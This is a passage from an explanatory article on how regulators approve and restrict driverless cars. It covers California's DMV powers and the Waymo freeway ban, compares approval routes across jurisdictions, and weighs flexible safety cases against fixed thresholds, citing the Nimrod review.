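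The new rules let the DMV restrict part of an operation by limiting its fleet size, location, speed or the weather it can drive in. In 2023, by contrast, the DMV suspended all of Cruise's driverless permits. Local emergency officials can also order vehicles out of an area, and companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave. Such an order could protect cars from a flood that their software misjudges, if officials know about the flood and the cars still have a connection.

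The DMV used its power to restrict where driverless cars operate when it barred Waymo's from freeways in November. According to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, the ban will last until Waymo demonstrates "effective corrective actions" for the failures that led to it. CBS News reports that the DMV will review Waymo's evidence on construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations before deciding whether service can resume. The DMV has not published a number of closures or a failure rate that Waymo must meet.

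Waymo will have to gather its road evidence in California with human specialists at the wheel, since the ban covers driverless testing. If a specialist steers away from the cones early, the company could replay the case in simulation and count it as a failure if the simulated car enters the lane. The DMV has good reason to ask for evidence from situations that differ from the November ones, because the June remedy did not prevent new failures.

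### The routes compared

The following table shows how each route deals with ODD limits, changes and remaining risk. The UN and Chinese entries describe rules that do not yet apply, and the British system is still incomplete.

| Route | Who checks that the system recognises its ODD limits? | What does an update or a new city trigger? | Who decides that the remaining risk is acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
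| UN Regulation 185 | A national approval authority | A new check if the change affects the approval | The approval authority |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | A national approval authority | The same, and member states control where the vehicles operate | The approval authority, using criteria that the manufacturer justifies |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | The government, for the intended locations and circumstances | Possible changes to the authorisation | The government, under its published safety principles |
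| China's GB 44721-2026 | The industry ministry and its test bodies | The manufacturer files updates, and the conditions of approval may limit the roads | The industry ministry |
| US federal law | The manufacturer | Nothing, unless a defect emerges | The manufacturer, until NHTSA intervenes |
| California permits | The DMV, largely from the manufacturer's description | A permit change for a wider ODD, but generally not for an update alone | The DMV |

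Safety cases, type approval and permits all have difficulty with software updates. A document on artificial intelligence in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained network as a new version that must be validated and assessed again before a controlled release. In practice, the manufacturer is usually the first to judge whether a change matters. Waymo apparently did not expect its August 2025 release to affect how its vehicles stop for school buses, so it might not have flagged the release under a rule that relied on the company to identify relevant updates.

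A new city can go unnoticed in the same way if the ODD is generic. The problem also arises across borders under the UN Regulation, because a manufacturer can seek approval from one country and use it in another. Draft text summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would give the receiving countries' authorities at least 30 days' notice before an approval that covers several territories. Two industry associations, OICA and CLEPA, opposed compulsory notice but supported sharing documents on safe operation during the approval process.

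### Flexible arguments or fixed thresholds

Developers argue that fixed requirements would suit some designs and exclude others that might be equally safe. A company that uses lidar and detailed maps needs different evidence from one that relies on cameras. Manufacturers can also prepare a system for a published test without improving it in other ways, whereas a safety case can address the hazards each system faces. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the UN approach as a structured argument in place of a single performance metric. Siddartha Khastgir of Warwick welcomed the adopted rules because they avoid fragmented national approaches that create extra work for developers (University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026)).

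Critics object that the company writes the argument, chooses the evidence and has a financial interest in the conclusion. The best-known warning is the loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Contractors had recently completed a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the hazard that probably caused the fire. People could likewise assume that a driverless fleet with a good record will be safe in a new city.

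The Nimrod was lost even though an outside adviser had endorsed its safety case, and Haddon-Cave criticised that adviser too. This strengthens the argument for independent tests, in which an assessor chooses road closures that the developer has not seen and records what the car does. An assessor who only reads the developer's argument is more likely to miss what the developer missed.

Numerical thresholds are harder to defend for deaths, because no company could drive enough before launch to show that it meets the EU's indicative figure. They are more practical for frequent events, such as wrong entries into closed lanes. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) contrast such metrics and checklists with another way to make the law more concrete, defining "safety" and "risk" precisely. A definition helps an assessor judge an unfamiliar design, but assessors can still disagree about how much risk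 is reasonable.

A regulator could keep the flexible safety case and add a few numerical requirements. For closed lanes, it could limit how often cars wrongly enter them and require companies to count every closure their cars encounter. It could also repeat a set of undisclosed tests after each major update. Companies would lose some freedom in choosing their evidence, and assessors would need their own simulators, tracks and specialists.
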